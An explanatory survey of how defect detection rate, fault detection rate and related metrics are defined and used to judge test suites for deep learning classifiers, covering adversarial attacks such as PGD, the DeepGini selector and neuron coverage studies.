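# Defect detection rate as a measure of a test suite's value in deep learning robustness work

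## What the defect detection rate measures

The defect detection rate measures how often a set of tests makes a deep learning model misbehave. Deep learning models are many-layered neural networks that learn their behaviour from training data instead of following rules that a programmer writes, but engineers test them much like other software, by supplying inputs and checking the outputs. If a model gives wrong answers on 30 of 100 test images, the defect detection rate for those images is 30%. Researchers use the rate to compare testing methods and to decide which data to label and which examples to train on next. They disagree about how much a high rate is worth. Some of the disagreement is substantive, and some arises because papers use the same name for different ratios.

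### Tests, failures and faults

A handwritten-digit classifier receives a small grey image and returns one of ten labels, from 0 to 9. Researchers usually train and test such classifiers on MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 digit images for training and 10,000 for testing. A test case is one such image and a way to decide whether the classifier's answer is acceptable. A test suite is a set of test cases, which a tester can select from existing images or generate.

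The oracle is whatever decides that an answer is wrong. For the digit classifier, it is a label. A person looked at the image and recorded a 7, so any other answer is an error. Labels are often the expensive part of testing. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepGD* that specialists may have to assign them by hand, sometimes several specialists to ensure correctness, while unlabelled data from a system in use tends to be plentiful. This has led to interest in test selection, which means choosing a few unlabelled inputs to spend a labelling budget on.

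When a model outputs a number, the failure count also depends partly on a convention, independent of the model, for which errors count as failures. For models that predict steering wheel angle from a photograph of the road, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, count a failure when the prediction misses the recorded angle by more than a threshold, and they average the count over thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, divide the range of angles into 25 two-degree intervals and treat each interval as a class. Under this method, a miss of 0.1 degrees is a failure if it crosses an interval boundary, while a miss of 1.9 degrees can pass if it stays within one interval.

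A failure is one test case on which the model misbehaves, which for a classifier means a misprediction. A fault is the shared cause of one or more failures. Suppose the training images contained very few sevens with a bar through the stem, and the classifier mistakes such sevens for twos. Forty test images of barred sevens then give forty failures, all caused by one fault. In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually trace the forty failures to a few lines of code. Engineers can rarely trace failures to a network's weights in the same way, so researchers estimate faults, for instance by grouping failures that look alike. The word "defect" in "defect detection rate" is unhelpful here, because people count failures when they calculate it.

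Fixing a network also differs from fixing ordinary software. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) stress in *RobOT* that developers retrain a network instead of patching it as a programmer patches a bug. Retraining means training the network further with the test cases as new examples. Zhang and colleagues distinguish retraining on the suite alone from retraining on the suite together with the original training data. Either way, many of the network's weights can change at once, including weights that matter for images the tester never looked at.

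### How an attack produces a suite

Testers can create images that the classifier gets wrong instead of waiting to find them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually within a fixed distance of the original, so that the model misclassifies it. An altered 7 should still look like a 7 to a person, so the tester keeps the old label as the oracle and does not have to pay anyone to relabel the image. Harel-Canada and colleagues compare this way of producing tests to fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks.

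The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output departs from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises it. PGD starts from a random point near the original image and moves every pixel a small step in that direction. If the result lies outside the permitted distance from the original, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Then it steps again. In symbols:

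x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels, α the step size, and Π the operation that returns the image to the permitted region. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step. Wang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran PGD with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the change to each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

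PGD became a benchmark because it seems hard to beat by much with gradients alone. Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. But PGD is a search, so its failure to break an image doesn't prove that the image can't be broken.

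### A ratio with two arguments

For a suite T and a model f, the defect detection rate is

DDR(T, f) = number of test cases in T on which f fails ÷ number of test cases in T

Harel-Canada and colleagues used the defect detection rate to examine whether activating more of a network's neurons produces better tests. They equate it with the attack success rate and compute both as 1 minus the model's accuracy on the altered suite. Their suites held 100 images each, so each wrong answer adds one percentage point. When all suites are the same size, ranking them by number of failures gives the same order as ranking them by rate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares selection methods on models for programming tasks and counts the failures among 200 selected inputs instead of computing a rate.

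The formula has two arguments, and people who quote a rate tend to mention only one. Some accuracy figures from Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, show why this matters. They trained two common network designs, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, on MNIST, and measured each on ordinary validation images and on images altered by two attacks, FGSM and JSMA. Subtracting their accuracies from 100% gives these detection rates:

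| Model | Ordinary images | FGSM images | JSMA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3.44% | 41.83% | 40.76% |
| VGG-16 | 0.65% | 39.02% | 40.43% |

Within a row the model is fixed, so the rate can be used to compare test suites. For ResNet-20, the FGSM images produce about twelve times as many failures per test case as the ordinary ones. The first column uses the same suite for every model, so it can be used to compare models, and VGG-16 ranks first. The other two columns don't allow that comparison because Rahman and Eisty ran each attack separately against each model, so 41.83% and 39.02% come from different images as well as different networks. They also adjusted the attack settings by hand to bring accuracy into a range that suited their experiment. The gap of under three points is therefore poor evidence about which network is more robust.

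The defect detection rate depends on the model as well as the suite. Suppose a digit classifier misclassifies 25 of the 100 images in a suite. A developer retrains it on all 100, runs the same suite again and counts 5 failures. The rate has fallen from 25% to 5% because the model changed, while the images stayed the same. Treating the rate as a measure of the suite alone would imply that the suite lost four fifths of its value because it was useful for retraining. The 5% also does not show that the classifier now reads unfamiliar digits better, since it was trained on these same images. Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit of retraining only on inputs that were not used in it.

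### From the detection rate to empirical robustness

If the suite comes from an attack on the model's own validation set, the complement of the detection rate has a name. Wang and colleagues, whose aim was to build a testing framework around retraining, define empirical robustness as the accuracy of a model on the adversarial examples that a given attack produces from a validation set against that model. Write V for the validation set and A(V, f) for the suite that attack A makes from V against f. Then

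empirical robustness of f = 1 − DDR( A(V, f), f )

One experiment therefore measures both the attack's detection rate and the model's accuracy under attack, and the two always add up to 100%. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples and tested them against the strongest attacks they tried. They reported an accuracy of more than 89% for their best MNIST network and 46% for their CIFAR10 network, which correspond to detection rates of just under 11% and 54%. If the tasks were comparable, a developer would rather ship the MNIST network, even though a tester looking for failures would prefer the CIFAR10 one.

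The model f occurs twice in that formula, so measuring the empirical robustness of the retrained model, f′, requires a fresh attack on f′. Running the old adversarial images on f′ may overstate its robustness, because the attack fitted those images to the weaknesses of f. In the example above, the drop to 5% therefore would not justify claiming an empirical robustness of 95%, even if all 100 images had come from PGD.

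### Precision and recall

Studies of ordinary software testing typically measure what share of the known faults a suite uncovers. As Aghababaeyan and colleagues note, testers there do not try to maximise the rate at which a program fails. The share of faults uncovered has a different denominator from the detection rate, much as recall has a different denominator from precision in information retrieval. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that are retrieved.

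For example, a classifier fails on 50 of the 1,000 digit images in a pool, and an analyst has traced those failures to five faults. Two testers each choose 20 images to label. Anna picks mostly barred sevens and finds 16 failures, all from one fault. Ben picks more varied images and finds 8 failures, from four faults.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per test case (detection rate) | 16/20 = 80% | 8/20 = 40% |
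| Share of all failures found | 16/50 = 32% | 8/50 = 16% |
| Share of all faults found | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |

The first two rows must give the same ranking when the suites are the same size, because each divides the same failure count by a constant. The last row reverses the ranking because it counts faults instead of failures.

When suites differ in size, the one with higher precision can have lower recall, even if everyone counts failures. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) reports a selection method that, on a small network for MNIST digits, reached a rate of 84.4% when it chose 5% of the available test cases and 62.1% when it chose 20%. Random selection found failures at a rate of 21.3%, which is a fair estimate of the failure rate in the whole pool. By that estimate, the smaller suite caught about 20% of all the failures in the pool (0.05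 × 84.4 ÷ 21.3), and the larger one about 58%. The method selected the easiest failures to find first, so its precision fell as the suite grew, while its recall nearly tripled. Someone who chose the smaller suite for its higher rate would miss most of the failures that the larger one caught.

The detection rate still has a practical advantage, because a tester can compute it from the labelled suite alone. Either form of recall also requires the total number of failures or faults in the pool. Finding that total means labelling the entire pool, and even then the number of faults is an estimate.

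### One name for several ratios

"Fault detection rate" needs the most care because researchers use it for different measures. Huang and colleagues use it for the defect detection rate, the number of misclassified test cases divided by the number selected. Aghababaeyan and colleagues count distinct faults, and divide the number a suite reveals by the largest number it could have revealed. Since each test case can reveal at most one fault, that maximum is the size of the suite or the number of faults in the whole dataset, whichever is smaller.

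The literature uses the same name for two calculations that can rank test suites in opposite order. One is based on the distinct faults a suite reveals, and the other on failures per test case. Suppose a dataset contains four faults, and a suite of ten inputs produces four failures, each from a different fault. The fault detection rate is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%. If a suite of three inputs from the same dataset produces two failures that share a single fault, the rate is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, because three inputs can reveal at most three faults. Counting failures per test case instead gives 40% for the suite of ten and 67% for the suite of three, which reverses the ranking.

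Papers still differ in what they count as a fault. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) reports that its selection method raises the fault detection rate by 18.3% on average. It counts each group of similar failures as one fault, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do. Rahman and Eisty also use the capped formula, but they appear to count every misclassified input as a fault, which makes their version a hybrid of precision and recall. A few of their published values exceed 1, including 1.0579 for random selection. The formula does not allow this, so small differences in their results deserve little weight.

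The definition of "attack success rate" also varies. Huang and colleagues, who report it alongside their fault detection rate, measure it relative to the inputs the model originally got right, as 1 minus the number of correct answers after the attack divided by the number before it. The method of Harel-Canada and colleagues also counts inputs that the model would have got wrong without any attack. The two methods' results hardly differ for an accurate model, but they do for a weaker one. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the accuracy of Rahman and Eisty's ResNet-20 fell from 89.58% to 69.42% after the FGSM attack. The attack success rate is 22.5% by Huang and colleagues' method and 30.6% by Harel-Canada and colleagues' method.

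| Name | Used by | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection rate, attack success rate | Harel-Canada and colleagues | failures | test cases in the suite |
| Failure rate, misprediction rate | Aghababaeyan and colleagues | failures | test cases in the suite |
| Fault detection rate | Huang and colleagues | failures | test cases in the suite |
| Fault detection rate | Rahman and Eisty | failures | suite size or all failures in the dataset, whichever is smaller |
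| Fault detection rate | Aghababaeyan and colleagues | distinct faults | suite size or all faults in the dataset, whichever is smaller |
| Attack success rate | Huang and colleagues | correct answers lost under attack | correct answers before the attack |

How a paper evaluates its suites shows which version of "fault detection rate" it uses. The rate measures faults if the paper groups failures before counting them, and failures if it computes a percentage directly from the labels. In the second case, the reader also needs to check the denominator.

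## The case for judging a suite by the failures it finds

People who judge a test suite by its detection rate usually start from the effort that labelling takes. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries spent about nine years labelling ImageNet, which has millions of images in more than 20,000 categories. A team testing its own classifier can manage a tiny fraction of that effort, and most of its labels will only confirm that the classifier was right. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model that sorts 70,000 short Wikipedia texts into 14 categories with 99.03% accuracy. A tester who labelled a random sample of those texts would check about 103 for every error found, compared with two for a suite whose detection rate was 50%. Dividing 1 by the detection rate gives the average number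 of labels needed to find one failure, which is probably the most practical reason to care about the rate.

A second argument is that a tester learns more from a failure than from a pass. If a model is right 99 times in 100, a pass is expected, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will handle the next similar input. A failure proves that the model has a problem, provided the label is correct. Feng and colleagues add that diagnosing failures helps developers understand what is wrong. The argument is good for someone looking for problems to repair, but weaker for someone who wants to know how often the model errs, because that person needs the passes too.

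The rate also requires no theory of how the network works. A tester compares predictions with labels and counts the mismatches, which an outsider can do without access to the network itself. Counting faults requires deciding which failures share a cause. Measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a suite activates above some threshold, requires looking inside the network and assuming that this activity matters.

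These arguments have shaped the field. Zhang and colleagues compare 15 selection methods. Researchers had already studied nine of them for their ability to find failures, six for their usefulness in retraining and four for estimating accuracy. DeepGini is one of the nine, and later work uses it as a baseline.

### How DeepGini ranks inputs

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. DeepGini turns them into a single score for each input t:

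ξ(t) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

N is the number of classes, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model outputs for t. If a two-class model outputs (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If it outputs (0.98, 0.02), the score is about 0.04. The score is highest when all the probabilities are equal, and for ten classes this maximum is 0.9.

DeepGini's formula comes from Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a collection is. If a bag of shapes is 90% triangles and 10% circles, two random draws with replacement match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They differ with probability 0.18, which is the bag's Gini impurity. DeepGini applies the same calculation to the probabilities a model assigns to each class. Feng and colleagues assume that the more mixed these probabilities are, the more likely the model is to be wrong.

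They illustrate the ranking with four inputs and three classes:

| Input | Model's output | Score | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.64 | 1 |
| A | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.62 | 2 |
| C | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.54 | 3 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.34 | 4 |

The tester runs the model on every unlabelled input, which costs very little compared with labelling, then sorts the inputs by score and buys labels from the top down. The tester can stop whenever the money runs out. If the ranking is good, the labels bought by then will have found more failures than the same number bought in random order.

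Starting with uncertain inputs matters more than the exact formula used to measure uncertainty. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy, a more familiar measure, behaves almost identically to their DeepGini score, which they prefer because it is simpler to compute. With only two classes, several such scores must rank inputs in the same order. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked positive and negative film reviews by DeepGini, by entropy, by the highest probability and by the gap between the top two probabilities, and all four methods had identical results.

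### Measuring how early the failures come

Reordering a suite doesn't change its detection rate, so researchers need another measure for a ranking. The usual choice is the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which comes from ordinary software testing. Despite the name, it counts failures here. For n tests of which k fail, let o₁ to o_k be the positions of the failures in the queue. Then

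APFD = 1 − (o₁ + o₂ + … + o_k) ÷ (k · n) + 1 ÷ (2n)

If three of ten tests fail and the failures are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the positions add up to 7 and APFD is 1 − 7/30 + 1/20, or about 0.82. If the failures are in positions 5, 8 and 10, the sum is 23 and APFD is about 0.28. The detection rate of the whole suite is 30% in both cases. But a tester who can label only four tests finds all three failures with the first order, a rate of 75%, and none with the second.

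A random order has an average APFD of 0.5. If k of n tests fail, the best possible value is 1 − k/(2n) and the worst is k/(2n), or 0.85 and 0.15 in this example. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1, which gives the two orders in the example scores of about 0.95 and 0.19. Li and colleagues give the formula without rescaling, so a perfect ranking reaches only 0.75 if half the tests fail. APFD values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows the failure rate and whether the researchers rescaled.

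### What DeepGini achieved

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained two networks for each. The baselines ranked tests by several kinds of neuron coverage, either putting the tests with the highest coverage first or repeatedly picking the test that added the most new coverage.

DeepGini's APFD was 0.984 when it ranked the 10,000 MNIST test images for LeNet-5, a small network. The coverage rankings scored between 0.023 and 0.658, so some were far worse than a random order. DeepGini took 0.45 seconds, while the slowest coverage ranking that finished took more than nine hours. When the researchers added almost 40,000 adversarial images, DeepGini scored 0.991 and no coverage ranking scored above 0.503.

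The differences are large, but the baselines were weak, and beating rankings that are worse than chance doesn't show much. The stronger evidence is that 0.984 is close to the best possible score and that other researchers have since found DeepGini hard to beat on ordinary test data.

Feng and colleagues also tried to show that the failures were useful. They split the adversarial images for each network into two halves, ranked the first half, added its top 10% to the training data and retrained. They then measured accuracy on the second half, all of which the original networks had misclassified. Average accuracy after retraining was 96% with the DeepGini ranking, compared with 83% to 85% with the coverage rankings. The gap was widest for a VGG-16 network on SVHN, where accuracy was 97% with DeepGini and 67% to 80% with the coverage rankings.

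This experiment supports DeepGini better than it supports the detection rate. Both halves came from the same pool of successful attacks, so nearly every image selected by any method must have been a failure of the original network. The coverage rankings would therefore have had a detection rate of about 100%, the same as DeepGini's, yet the networks retrained on their selections were 11 to 13 points less accurate. The difference must have come from which failures each method chose. The published results table also has no random selection for comparison. The 96% was measured on the second half, which consisted of attacks on the original networks, so it is not the empirical robustness of the retrained ones.

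### When confidence is a poor guide to error

DeepGini assumes that a model is more likely to be wrong when it spreads its probabilities over several classes. Feng and colleagues concede that this isn't always true, since a model can give a wrong class a clearly higher probability than the right one. Aghababaeyan and colleagues object that the outputs of a poorly trained model are unreliable, and so is any selection based on them.

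In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested eight methods for finding failures on five image collections, with two networks for each. The labelling budget was at most 10% of the test set. They reported test relative coverage, which is the number of failures found as a share of the most that the budget allowed. This is the same measure as Rahman and Eisty's capped ratio.

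On the original test sets, the simple methods did best. MaxP, which picks the inputs with the lowest top probability, averaged 0.70 and DeepGini averaged 0.69, compared with 0.14 for random selection. MaxP and DeepGini were both among the top three for all ten networks, ahead of methods that train an additional model to predict failures.

The cap hides the difference between two situations. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.44%, so it failed on 1,256 of 10,000 images. With a budget of 1,000 labels, DeepGini scored 0.54, which means it found about 540 failures, a detection rate of 54%. Random selection would have found about 126. DeepGini therefore needed fewer than two labels per failure, compared with about eight for random selection. LeNet-5 on MNIST had only 113 failures. DeepGini scored 0.95 and found about 107 of them, but because there were so few to find, its detection rate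 was under 11%. Ranking the two suites by detection rate alone would put the LeNet-5 selection far below the CIFAR-10 one, even though it found a much larger share of the available failures.

Hu and colleagues then created two kinds of difficult input. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the most promising candidates, combines them and alters them at random. The alterations changed contrast and brightness or added blur and noise, within a limit meant to preserve what the image showed. For MNIST, the search produced:

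- uncertain but correct inputs, for which the model's answer was right, its top probability was at most 0.5 and its lead over the runner-up was at most 0.01;
- confident but wrong inputs, for which the answer was wrong and the top probability was above 0.95.

By the DeepGini formula, an input of the first kind always scores at least 0.5 and one of the second kind always scores below 0.1. DeepGini will therefore tend to rank the correct answers ahead of the errors. The researchers added one kind at a time, and added as many inputs as the tester could afford to label. The averages over all ten networks, with a budget of 10%, were as follows:

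| Selection method | Original tests | With uncertain but correct inputs | With confident but wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| MaxP | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

DeepGini did no better than chance when the pool included inputs that the network was uncertain about but classified correctly. The performance of ATS and PRIMA fell less. ATS spreads its choices over different patterns of confusion between classes, while PRIMA alters the inputs and the network many times and learns from how the predictions change.

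This was close to a worst case, because the number of added inputs equalled the budget and a method that ranked all of them first would have found no failures. Hu and colleagues suggest that ordinary test sets contain few such inputs. Still, the weakness also appears with ordinary images. In the CIFAR-10 example, the network had correctly classified about 460 of the 1,000 ordinary images that DeepGini selected.

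In the last column, DeepGini found practically none of the added errors on any network, while random selection found about 9% of them. But DeepGini found no fewer of the original errors than before. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, DeepGini's score fell from 0.95 to 0.11, mostly because there were now over 1,100 failures to find instead of 113. It still found about 110 failures in 1,000 labels. The detection rate therefore stayed at about 11%, and a tester who looked only at that rate would not notice that the pool had gained 1,000 errors that the network made with high confidence.

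Hu and colleagues report an average drop of 39.8% for the confident errors. Two of their tables give different starting figures for two of the methods, so the figures for individual methods are safer to use than that average.

They also split each test set in half, retrained the networks with inputs selected from one half added to the training data, and measured accuracy on the other half. With the original tests, DeepGini's selections raised accuracy by 4.04 points on average and random selections by 1.62. With uncertain but correct inputs in both halves, DeepGini's selections raised accuracy by 0.29 points, random selections lowered it by 0.97, and 55 of 80 retrained networks became less accurate. With confident errors, the gains were 2.29 and 0.54. DeepGini did better than random selection in all three conditions. Some of the losses may also come from how they measured accuracy. The original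 network classified every uncertain but correct input correctly by a very small margin, so almost any retraining could make it misclassify some of them.

### Selectors since 2023

Researchers have continued to build methods that look for failures, including *MetaSel* (2025), which is for networks adapted from an existing model. Two selectors from 2026 address the weaknesses that Hu and colleagues examined.

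Li and colleagues combine two scores. They calculate both by comparing the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of labelled training examples. The first score is high when the input lies almost as close to another class as to the predicted one. The second is high when the input is unlike the training examples of the predicted class, even if no other class is a plausible alternative. An unusual image that the network misclassifies with confidence can therefore still rank at the top.

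They compared their method, DuFP, with 22 others on six collections, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. Half of each adversarial set consisted of ordinary inputs and half of attacked ones. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and beat DeepGini by 5.9% on average. The average hides most of what is interesting:

| Collection | DeepGini, ordinary | DuFP, ordinary | DeepGini, adversarial | DuFP, adversarial |
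|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| SVHN | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| AGNews (news articles) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| DBPedia (Wikipedia texts) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On ordinary data, DeepGini performs only slightly worse than a method published seven years later. On three of the adversarial sets, it is no better than a random order. A likely reason is that attacks such as PGD keep raising the loss after the predicted label has flipped, which can leave the network very confident in the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues reported 0.991 for a mixture of ordinary and adversarial digits, so this doesn't happen with every attack and network. A tester who expects adversarial inputs should check how DeepGini performs on those attacks before relying on it.

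Li and colleagues were surprised that most recent methods did not consistently outperform the old uncertainty scores. Average ranks ranged from 5.8 to 8.3 for the uncertainty methods and from 5.8 to 10.7 for the newer methods compared with DuFP.

Liu and colleagues instead use checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Their method selects 30 checkpoints and measures how much each one's probabilities for an input differ from the final network's. It adds this measure to a score for how close the final network's top two probabilities are. Larger differences between the checkpoints and the final network move an input up the queue, even if the final network is confident about it.

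The researchers measured the area under the curve of failures found, divided by the area for a perfect ranking. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, their method scored 0.952 with one network and 0.908 with another, compared with 0.942 and 0.909 for DeepGini. The gain was larger for one of the networks that classified film reviews, from 0.725 to 0.844. On adversarial images, the averages were 0.937 for their method, 0.895 for DeepGini and 0.834 for a random order. The random order scored well above 0.5 because so many of the images were failures that testing them in any sequence chosen at random revealed failures quickly.

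Both methods find more failures than DeepGini in most of these tests, but DuFP requires the training data and the network's internal representations, and Liu and colleagues' method requires checkpoints that many developers delete or keep private. An outside tester who sees only the model's probabilities can still use DeepGini, but will tend to miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

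## How the detection rate was used to test neuron coverage

The coverage rankings that DeepGini easily outperformed came from an older idea, that a good suite activates many of a network's neurons. Neuron coverage is easy to measure because it doesn't need labels, but it can't show whether any answer is wrong. Its supporters expected suites with high coverage to find more failures. Several research groups tested this expectation, using the detection rate as the standard for judging coverage.

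### What neuron coverage counts

A neuron in a network adds up weighted inputs, transforms the total and passes on a single number. It counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses. For a suite T,

NC(T) = number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T ÷ number of neurons in the network

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced the measure with a toy network of eight neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. A picture of a red car activates five of the neurons, so its coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. Suppose a tester adds a picture of a face that activates four neurons, two of them new. The coverage of the two-picture suite is 7/8. A third picture that activates only some of those seven neurons adds nothing. (The printed formula counts neurons that are active for every input in the suite, which doesn't fit the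 paper's description and is probably a slip.)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of ordinary test images on eight networks, after rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a suite executes. If a program misbehaves only on one particular number, random tests will almost certainly miss the bug, but a coverage report will show that some lines never ran. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks because their learned rules are in the weights. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

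The argument for neuron coverage is that rare combinations of features go untested. In the toy network, one neuron responds to noses and another to red things. If the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car, ordinary testing will rarely reveal the error, since few pictures contain red noses. This is a good argument for testing unusual inputs, but a weaker one for counting each neuron's activation separately. An ordinary face and a red car would together activate both neurons and give the same coverage score as the clown.

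Pei and colleagues warned that high coverage alone might not produce many errors, so DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate a new neuron and also make several similar networks disagree. The disagreement serves as the oracle. On a laptop, the tool took about a second on average to find an input that exposed an error, and its inputs had 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of random ones. But because the search was designed to produce disagreement, the errors it found are not evidence that coverage itself exposes errors.

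### DeepGauge and the case for finer criteria

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) replaced the single threshold with finer measures in *DeepGauge*. They recorded each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data. One measure divides that range into sections (1,000 or 10,000 in their experiments) and counts how many the suite reaches. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of the range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the top. Other measures record which neurons are the most active in each layer. The researchers reasoned that inputs that put a network into more varied internal states should be more likely to expose varied defects.

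Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images, from one attack at a time, to the 10,000 MNIST test images. For a small network called LeNet-4, adding images from JSMA, an attack that alters a few influential pixels, raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a higher chance of detecting defects.

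The experiment can't support much of that conclusion. Coverage can't fall when a tester adds inputs to a suite, and these suites had doubled in size. The results don't include a suite enlarged with 10,000 ordinary images, which would have shown how much of the increase came from size alone. In one counterexample, adding images from the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, left LeNet-4's strong activation coverage at exactly 13.5%, so a tester can add thousands of images designed to make a network fail without changing this measure.

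### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues avoided the problem of size by giving every suite 100 images. They also varied coverage deliberately, by adding a term to two attacks, PGD and CW. In the CW version, the attack looks for a change δ to image x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

W(x + δ) + size(δ) + λ · Σ D( a(x + δ), U )

W is low when the model gives a wrong answer, and size(δ) is the largest change to any pixel. The last term, which is new, compares the activations a in a layer with U, a pattern in which all neurons are equally active. D measures how far apart the two patterns are, and the sum runs over the layers the tester has chosen. Reducing this term tends to increase the activity of less active neurons. The weight λ sets the importance of coverage relative to the attack's other goals.

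The researchers ran the attacks on four networks for MNIST digits, two for CIFAR10 photographs and two that predict steering angles. They produced 2,095 test suites by varying the weight, the target layer and the attack settings. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% relative to the unaltered images. The method was less reliable at high thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.75, average coverage fell for both steering networks.

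The researchers then calculated the correlation between coverage and detection rate across the suites, once for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rise together in a straight line, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The researchers called a correlation of 0.7 or higher strong. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

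The two exceptions, correlations of 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit network under the same attack at neighbouring thresholds, so they are little more than one finding. When the researchers attacked that network with PGD instead, the correlations at those thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that raising coverage makes it harder to generate an effective suite, which the correlations support less well. Only one of the negative correlations was strong, and many were close to zero. ResNet56, one of the two photograph networks, had positive correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 in five of its eight results. A suite's coverage was a poor predictor of its detection rate, and the direction of the relationship depended on the network.

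The better evidence for harm is what happened to attack success as the weight increased:

| Weight of the coverage term (λ) | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

The fall is steady and large, but that is ordinary for a search with two goals, which usually gives up some of one to get more of the other. Rewarding greener images would probably have lowered attack success too, but that wouldn't mean green images make bad tests. The table does show that aiming for coverage isn't an easy way to find failures, since the attack that didn't aim for it found the most. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and say they don't claim neuron coverage is useless.

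### When every suite scores 100%

About 23% of the suites, or roughly 480, had an attack success rate of 100%. The detection rate can't rank these suites against each other. One might contain slightly altered photographs that make the network fail in many different ways, while another might contain heavy noise that the network always labels as a frog.

This ceiling probably also explains why eight of the 64 correlations have no value, though the paper gives no reason. The eight make up all the CW results for two networks, one for digits and one for steering. A correlation is undefined when one of the measures never varies. Coverage must have varied in these suites, because the paper reports correlations between coverage and another property for the same networks under the same attack. The detection rate was therefore most likely the same in every suite, probably 100%. If so, the CW results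 for these two networks couldn't have shown any benefit from coverage, however large.

### Natural images and varied answers

Besides the detection rate, Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether the images still looked natural and whether the network's predictions were spread over many classes.

Two automatic scores from research on image generators measured naturalness. The Inception Score is high when another network can recognise each image clearly and the images cover many categories. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of images differs from the originals, so lower is better. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so naturalness was tested only on the four networks for photographs and steering. Of 64 correlations, one strongly supported the idea that more coverage goes with more natural images, while 44 went in the opposite direction.

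The FID results mostly show the same trend, but 8 of the 32 correlations with FID are negative, all of them small. The paper is therefore wrong to say that increasing coverage invariably increases FID. More than half of the PGD results for naturalness were not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to PGD's fixed limit on pixel changes, which leaves little room for naturalness to vary.

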